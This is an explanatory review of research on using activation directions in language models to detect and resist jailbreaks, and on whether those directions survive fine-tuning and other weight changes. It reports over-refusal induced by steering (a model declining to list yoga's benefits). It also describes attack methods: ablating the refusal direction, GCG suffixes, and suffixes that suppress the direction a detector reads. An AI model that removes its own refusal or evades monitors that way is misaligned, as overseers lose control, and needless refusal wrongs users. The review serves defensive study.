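# Activation Directions as a Defence Against Jailbreaks, and Whether They Survive Changes to a Model's Weights

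## Activations, directions, jailbreaks and weight changes

A language model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while answering a prompt. An activation direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers that correlates with some property of the prompt or the coming answer, such as the request being harmful or the model being about to refuse it. Researchers can find such a direction from a few hundred example prompts. They can then detect the property by measuring how strongly a new prompt activates the direction, or push the model toward a behaviour by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. Both methods offer a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.

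Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that a detector based on activation directions needs less compute than a second model that checks for attacks, adds little delay and reads the model's internal state, which a text filter cannot do. But the defender finds the direction using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts on a model with one set of weights (the numbers set by training). Attackers then send prompts unlike any of those, and the developer compresses the model to save money or tunes it for a customer without updating the detector.

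A small change to a model's weights can be enough to stop it refusing a harmful request. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers from the public dataset Alpaca, it complied. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused. Neither dataset contains anything that condones robbery. A defender with a direction from the original model would have to test it on each new model to know whether it works there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, caution that a direction from one model, task or set of prompts may not carry over to another, and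 that a finding about one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) may not hold for the next.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps one running vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream and described it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token in the model's vocabulary. Each layer then makes two additions, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in this form:

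x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters each block.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its output stays there until a later layer adds the opposite. The same is true of a vector that a defender adds at a middle layer, so later layers receive it too.

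The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and no single entry is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjusting every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead of individual entries that represent harm. For the same reason, a direction has meaning only relative to a particular set of weights. Two models trained separately share no axes, but a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's axes, which is why reusing a direction is plausible at all. How far the fine-tuned model then departs from those axes has to be measured.

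A direction is also specific to a layer and a token position. Chat models place the user's request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Cao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. The results at these two positions differ sharply.

### Finding a direction and using it

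The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the averages:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and every template token after the request. That gave them many candidate vectors per model. They kept the one that did best on 32 further prompts of each kind, judged by whether removing it stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and how little else it disturbed. (As the title has it, they found that one direction was enough to control refusal in each of 13 chat models.)

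The length of the vector r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives a direction d of length 1. The dot product d·h, or projection, measures how far an activation h lies along d, and a threshold on it gives a simple detector. A probe is also a detector, but its weights are learned from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. Training adjusts the probe's direction to separate the examples as well as possible, whereas the difference in means depends only on the two averages.

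Detection leaves the model as it is. Two further operations change it. Activation addition pushes the activation along the direction by an amount a:

h' = h + a·d

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h' = h − d(d·h)

For example, if h = (4, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the projection of h onto d is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Ablation subtracts 4d = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Adding 3d = (1.8, 2.4) to the original h gives (5.8, 4.4), whose projection is 3.48 + 3.52 = 7. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to d.

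Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They add r in full, so a equals the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. They apply ablation at every token and every layer, so that no layer can write the direction back in. Addition is the useful operation for a defender. Ablation tests what the direction does, and someone who has the weights can use it as an attack.

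Addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it began. With a = 3, a prompt at 4 ends at 7 and a prompt at 0 ends at 3. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, since the result depends on how much of the behaviour the model was already showing. An addition large enough to make the model refuse a disguised harmful request may also make it refuse a harmless one.

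### Where the approach came from

These methods were developed in 2023 on models that are now old. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the result by an injection coefficient and added it at a chosen layer. Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the most effective layer made the model mention weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

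*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider programme and divided it into reading and control, and a later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps that division. In an early jailbreak test, Zou, Phan and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a direction in the model Vicuna-13B that separated the two kinds with over 90% accuracy, even when they attached jailbreaks that succeeded against the model. The unmodified model refused 65% of harmful instructions under a hand-written jailbreak and 16% under a machine-generated one. Adding the direction raised those figures to 78% and 81%, but the share of benign instructions that the model followed without an attack fell from 94% to 86%. A conditional version, which pushes each activation further toward whichever side it already lies on, raised the refusal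 rates to 84% and 83%, and the model followed 88% of benign instructions.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced averaging over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters, so most of what was irrelevant cancelled out. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they steered in Llama 2 Chat. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 when they added the vector and 0.56 when they subtracted it. Larger multipliers made the model's free text worse, and the method still has this limit on how strongly it can steer.

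### Jailbreaks, and how researchers score a defence

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists four broad kinds of jailbreak. A direct override tells the model to disregard its rules. Role-play wraps the request in a story or a persona. Obfuscation disguises the request's wording. Multi-step manipulation spreads the request over several turns, each of which may look harmless. People can write all of these by hand, but automated attacks search for a prompt that works. Some use a second language model to draft and revise the prompt, and others look for a string of characters, often gibberish, to append to the request. The best-known method for finding such strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It needs access to a model's weights, but the strings it finds sometimes work on other models.

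The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a compliant, harmful answer. ASR depends on the model as well as the attack. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues report that human-written jailbreaks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Llama-2 7B and 28.4% against Qwen 7B, while GCG, run separately for each request, succeeded 34.5% and 79.5% of the time. ASR also depends on how compliance is judged. Counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" is quick but doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is harmful or even coherent, so most studies now have another language model judge each answer. Cao and colleagues used two such judges, which agreed on compliance for 98.7% of the answers from their adapter-tuned models. Small differences in ASR between papers that use different judges mean little.

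Whether the attacker took the defence into account matters more. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular model or defence. Replaying old jailbreaks against a new defence is not adaptive, however strong they once were. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines one defence of the kind discussed here, concludes from earlier work that such tests systematically overestimate robustness. An ASR near zero is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the defence was not tested against adaptive attacks.

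Defences can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues induced it deliberately by adding the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, which then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A defence that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so an ASR is close to useless without a figure for over-refusal.

The standard summary for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one to decide which prompts to flag. For example, if three harmful prompts score 5, 6 and 7 and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, a detector that flags anything above 4 makes no mistakes. If an update to the model then lowers every score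 by 3, the harmful prompts score 2, 3 and 4, and the detector flags nothing, even though the ranking is still perfect and AUROC is still 1. If the update instead raised every score by 3, the detector would flag two of the three harmless prompts. Users experience the detector's operating point, which is its false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use.

### What changes when the weights change

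Developers alter models in many ways, and the alterations differ a good deal in kind.

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Adjusts some or all weights so that the model imitates example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts weights so that the model's own answers earn a higher reward score |
| LoRA adapter | Adds a small trained correction to chosen weight matrices and leaves the originals alone |
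| Distillation | Trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs |
| Quantisation | Rounds weights, and in some schemes activations, to fewer bits |
| Pruning | Sets weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers |
| Model merging | Combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the least resource-intensive way to customise a model, and most studies here use it. Engineers often call folding a finished adapter into its own base model "merging", but this only adds the adapter's correction to the weights it was already correcting. Model merging in the strict sense combines models with different training histories, often by adding their task vectors (each one a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its starting point). Different kinds of weight change can also be combined. For example, QLoRA trains an adapter on top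 of a quantised model.

How well probes survive a change to a model's weights depends on both the size of the change and the type of training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on the small model Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

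A distilled model whose activation vectors have fewer dimensions than its teacher's cannot use the teacher's direction, and pruning that removes layers renumbers the layers that remain. Duan therefore defines an update as a change that keeps the architecture and the tokeniser, so that layer 12 before the update still corresponds to layer 12 after it.

### Angle, detection and steering

A defender who has kept a direction from the old model can test whether the new model's own direction still points the same way, whether the old detector still works on the new model, and whether the old vector still steers it. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others.

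Researchers compute the direction again on the new model and measure the angle between it and the old one. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that, in models that write code, harmful fine-tuning turned harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°, compared with 20.4° when the researchers trained with their defence, SafeHold. The cosines of those angles are about 0.58 and 0.94. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are very close to 90° apart, so even after the larger turn, the old and new directions still have a good deal in common.

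How much a rotation harms a detector depends on how spread out the scores are. If the difference in means rotates by 54.4° and keeps its length, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along the old direction shrinks to 58% of its original size. The detector would still rank prompts almost perfectly, but only if the scores were tightly clustered around each average. A detector can also fail without any rotation if every score shifts past the threshold.

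Cao and colleagues fitted probes to detect harmful requests on eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions, 84 of which had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant with such requests. At the last token of the request, AUROC never fell below 0.9987, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, AUROC stayed at 0.981 or above, but in the models with weakened refusal the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives a rule for distinguishing calibration failure from a real loss of separability. Only the calibration has failed if a probe refitted on the new model has nearly the same AUROC as before (a median change within 0.01) while the frozen probe's false-positive rate is off target. A median AUROC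 loss of 0.02 or more, with most of the changes negative, counts as a real loss of separability.

Steering depends on how the later layers respond to the vector, which no detector measures. Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that a direction that works for reading may not work for control. To test whether an old vector still steers a changed model, one can put it into that model and count the refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) does this for a version of Llama-2-7b-chat tuned on medical data, with the direction written into the weights of one layer instead of added at run time. Placing the original model's refusal direction at the layer where the tuned model's own direction now sits cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%. On one of the other attack measures, the rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

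## Which directions carry refusal and harm recognition, and what jailbreaks do to them

Researchers often call the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts "the refusal direction", which assumes that there is only one such direction and that it represents refusal. A defender needs to know whether both assumptions are true. If a model has several refusal directions, a defence that strengthens one may leave the others open to attack. If the direction tracks refusal more than harm, activation along it will be weakest when a jailbreak has prevented the refusal.

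### One direction in 13 chat models

The main evidence for a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, whose 13 models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. With a candidate vector for every layer and template token, they needed a way to compare candidates without generating thousands of answers. They used the fact that each model opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens as the first word of the answer, the refusal metric is its log-odds:

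refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 2.2 when P is 0.9, 0 when P is 0.5 and −4.6 when P is 0.01.

For each candidate, they computed the average metric on harmful prompts with the candidate ablated and on harmless prompts with it added. They also measured how much ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They kept the candidate with the lowest metric on harmful prompts, provided that adding it raised the metric on harmless prompts above zero and that the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector so close to the output might stop refusals merely by blocking the word "I".

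The chosen vectors came from very different depths, such as layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. They also differed in strength. Adding the vector raised the metric on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, barely above the point where refusal becomes more likely than not.

Arditi and colleagues then tested the vectors on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Ablating the direction cut refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

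The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal is weaker than the evidence that it is sufficient. On 159 requests from HarmBench, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time, but only 4.4% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time with it and 74.8% without. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the gap. If refusal depended entirely on one direction, a system prompt should not have been able to restore it once that direction was removed.

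Ablation hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge and maths, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse. Arditi and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and concede that their "refusal direction" might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

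### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

The same researchers studied how an adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B affects the model's activations. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refuses, each alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was high for the requests alone and with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

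Much of the change came from a few attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they wrote much less of the refusal direction into the residual stream.

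This result comes from one suffix on one small model. It seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter the direction the team extracted from Vicuna. The two results are compatible if one team mostly measured refusal and the other mostly measured harm recognition.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find refusal directions, rather than subtracting averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The resulting vectors had fewer side effects than the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, ablating one lowered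 the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 56.7, while ablating the difference in means lowered it to 52.8.

They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. They trained a set of N vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, so that every combination with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

A region of this shape is a cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter should work. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the worst of these performed much more poorly in cones with more dimensions. This decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

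A cone does not by itself prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, since perpendicular vectors can still feed into the same one. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, although each new one worked less well than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together let through more harmful requests than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

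That last result is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain. The number of mechanisms is still uncertain. The researchers trained every direction on the same example answers, generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct directions.

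The refusal direction also depends on which prompts are used to compute it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained hate speech or requests for help with crimes. Others contained requests that were incomplete, treated the model as human or needed abilities it lacks, and one contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

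When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction computed from general safety prompts, the models stopped refusing most such prompts but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Those remaining refusals may matter little to a defender, since they include refusals to guess at an unfinished question. In a more worrying result, ablating the safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B on a mixed pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 prompt sets reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the first result unless the pool contained few general safety prompts, but they still show how much a direction can depend on the prompts used to compute it.

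Joad and colleagues assembled 200 test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding almost any of the 11 directions pushed both refusal rates toward 100%, and Gemma with the safety direction refused every prompt. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's rates almost unchanged at 50% and 47%. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as human, the model stressed that it was not human, while the directions from safety prompts led it to mention harm or illegality.

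Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic and wording, which differ between the standard collections of prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts: a question the model could not answer because it concerned something invented or unsupported, a question it should not answer for safety reasons, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than most of the cosines Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because the prompts matched so closely.

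A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished the unanswerable questions from their answerable versions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the unanswerable questions reached only 58 to 63% on the safety prompts, where chance is 50%. A detector trained in the usual way, on harmful and harmless requests, may therefore flag an innocent question about a person who does not exist. Son and colleagues read the activations at the final token of the prompt, and their result suggests that a probe there picks up a good deal of refusal as well as harm.

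### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Harm and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The paper compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. Cao and colleagues later used the same two positions to test frozen probes.

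*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary of their paper of the same title, reports that activations grouped differently at the two positions. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, so a harmful request that it would accept sat among the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the request, they clustered by whether the request was harmful. A harm direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at that earlier token.

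Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusal alone cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and had it reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harm direction changed its reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

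The researchers took this to mean that adding the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. A reader of the summary objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction mostly encodes the tokens models use to refuse, and that their meaning depends on context. If so, adding the direction would make "No" more likely whatever the model had computed about harm. The test clearly shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction leaves the harm judgement unchanged.

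Across the jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some prompts. In those cases the model still represented the request as harmful and answered it anyway. This favours reading the harm direction to detect attacks, and it fits the results of Cao and colleagues, whose frozen probes did better at the end of the request. However, the harm direction varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did, so a defender who computes it from requests about weapons, for example, cannot assume that it covers fraud.

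### Across languages, and how many examples a direction needs

Language makes little difference to the refusal direction. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction computed from the English prompts sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in most languages on the three models they tested.

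Even before any ablation, the models were safer in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba. Ablating the English direction raised its Yoruba figure to 87%, so the direction had still been producing some refusals in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts often lie closer together outside English. A defender can therefore probably use one direction for many languages, but a harmful request in Yoruba may not reach a detection threshold chosen on English prompts.

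The number of prompts behind a direction varies a lot between studies. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 of each kind, and Joad and colleagues over 32. How many are enough depends on how consistent the examples are. Suppose that each example is a pair of prompts, that the difference between their activations has length 1, and that any two of these differences have an average cosine of c. If the examples are independent, the cosine between the direction estimated from n pairs and the one that unlimited data would give is roughly

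√( c / (c + (1 − c)/n) )

With c = 0.5, 32 pairs give a cosine of 0.98. With c = 0.05, 32 pairs give 0.79 and 128 pairs give 0.93.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that this consistency also predicts how well a vector steers. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of examples were better separated along the vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. These were not jailbreak tests, so they bear on refusal only by analogy.

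Adding more examples of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but cannot extend it to other kinds of request. The mixed direction of Joad and colleagues suggests that a defender who can use only a limited number of examples should choose varied ones.

### How an added vector takes effect

An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token, then takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens and writes the result into the residual stream. A steering vector could change either step. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which step matters for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

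For each new token they ran the model without the vector, saved the attention weights, and then imposed those weights on a run with the vector. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, so it hardly depends on changing where the heads attend. When they instead froze what the heads draw from each token, steering lost 64%. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to what the heads write cost 47%, and removing its direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks cost 45%. (These losses overlap and do not add up to a total.)

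The arithmetic of attention makes the result less surprising. Let a_j be a head's weight on token j, x_j that token's activation, and W the matrix that turns activations into the head's output. If a defender adds the vector s at every token, then, leaving out normalisation, the head writes

Σ a_j (x_j + s)W = Σ a_j x_j W + sW

because the weights a_j add up to 1. The extra term sW is the same wherever the head attends. Cheng and colleagues looked at which words this term makes more likely, and for one head in Gemma they included "prohibition" and "forbidding". The equation holds only for a vector added at every token. If the defender adds it at one token, its effect through a head depends on how much the head attends there.

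The suffix attack on Qwen 1.8B worked by drawing attention away from the request. Adding a vector supplies the missing signal by a route that does not depend on attention, without bringing attention back to the request. This may be why steering can restore refusals even when a suffix has stopped the heads that normally respond to the request from attending to it. However, no one has traced both effects in the same model.

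Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference in means with vectors trained in two other ways at the same layer. In Gemma and Llama, the three vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the connections through which they acted overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections identified for one vector carried most of the effect of another. Roughly a tenth of the connections after the steering layer accounted for 85% of the effect, measured by the change in the model's preferred next tokens. Two vectors can therefore point in different directions and still have nearly the same effect, so a large angle between an old refusal direction and a new one does not prove that the old one has stopped working.

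The researchers could set about 85% of the vector's entries to zero in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen while keeping most of its effect. In Llama, a version that kept just 9 of the 3,072 entries was only about 5% less effective on one set of harmful requests. Training can evidently concentrate a signal in a few entries, even though the model's design doesn't favour any of them. The study covers only refusal and one steering layer per model.

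### Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector by taking the mean activation at the last token of the instruction for requests with the jailbreak and subtracting the mean for the same requests without it. The jailbreaks included personas, unusual answer formats and machine-generated suffixes, yet their vectors had average cosine similarities with one another of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

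They then subtracted the vectors while the model ran on jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. In those four models, when they subtracted a vector derived from one type of jailbreak, between 0 and 14% of attacks across all types still succeeded. With a random vector of the same length, 57 to 71% did. Even the vector derived from gibberish suffixes worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

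Weakening the harm signal is a plausible common factor among jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues computed a harm direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, activations at the end of the instruction had lower cosine similarity to this direction for successful jailbreaks than for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. To see how much this mattered, they removed the harm direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of previously successful attacks that still succeeded.

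| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harm direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

Removing the harm direction made the vectors much less effective in four of these models, so that direction was an important part of them. But they still worked better than a random vector, and in MPT 7B the removal made almost no difference. The jailbreaks evidently share something else as well, unless a single difference in means missed some of the harm signal, a possibility that Ball and colleagues raise.

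The size of the drop in the harm signal poorly predicted how often a jailbreak succeeded. The "distractors" and "poems" jailbreaks tended to produce the largest drops, but "poems" succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for the most successful jailbreak. The "evil confidant" jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time against Qwen1.5 14B, despite a comparatively small drop.

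Part of the problem may be the measure, because cosine similarity depends on an activation's total length as well as its projection onto the harm direction. An activation of length 5 with a projection of 4 has a cosine of 0.8. If a long jailbreak adds unrelated content at right angles to the harm direction and the activation's length rises to 8, the cosine falls to 0.5 while the projection is still 4. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by comparing with random suffixes of equal length and by measuring the heads' output along the direction. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with requests that had nothing added, so some of the drop they found could come from the extra text.

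Their findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the harm signal survived some jailbreaks, because a signal can weaken and still be strong enough to mark a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also describes harm and refusal as separable directions and reports that jailbreaks suppress them before the model starts its answer.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector as a defence also made the models less accurate on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. The defence was not tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it.

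### Relying on one direction

A defender can usually make a model refuse by adding a single direction to its activations. Deciding when to add it is harder, because the vector contains no information about whether the current request is harmful. The defender must either assess each prompt separately for harm or limit the vector's strength so that it only triggers refusal on prompts the model was already close to refusing.

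For detection, the token where the direction is read and the prompts used for training matter more than the method of computing the direction. A direction read at the end of the template largely tracks what the model is about to do, so a successful jailbreak will tend to lower the score along with the chance of refusal. A harm direction read at the end of the request should hold up better. Its threshold still needs to be set using jailbreak prompts in several languages and categories of harm, because the signal can be weaker on those prompts than on plain English requests.

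A single direction is least adequate for making refusal harder to remove. In the models Wollschläger and colleagues studied, other directions could control refusal with almost no change along the difference-in-means direction. Refusal-feature adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse while one refusal direction is suppressed, may therefore not protect against attacks on the others. This independence could help a detector, because it could still read the other directions if an attack suppressed only one.

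However, an attacker can target more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a suffix could suppress a chosen independent direction, and such suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker who knows which direction a detector uses may therefore be able to suppress that one too. Using several directions would make the attack harder, but only if they are independent in the model's computation, because directions at right angles to each other can still weaken together.

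## Detecting jailbreaks by reading activations

When a detector flags a prompt, the developer can block the request, send it to a slower check or steer the model toward refusing. An attacker must therefore get a harmful answer while keeping the detector's score from crossing the threshold. How hard the detector is to evade depends on which layers and tokens it reads and how it combines them.

### From one layer to several

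The simplest detector is a linear probe on one layer. It takes the activation h at a chosen token, usually the last one of the prompt, and computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 0, the score is 0.5, and if it is 2, the score is 0.88. Training determines w and b, often from a few hundred harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.

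In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector for models that accept images as well as text. It reads many layers and needs no training. They first collected 20 tokens associated with refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". Their refusal vector r has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for each of those 20 and a 0 for the rest. It differs from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which lies in the residual stream.

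To compare the two kinds of space, HiddenDetect takes the activation at the prompt's final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses only after the last layer to score possible next words. This gives a vocabulary-length vector v for each layer l, and the detector computes its cosine similarity to r:

F_l = (v_l · r) / (|v_l| |r|)

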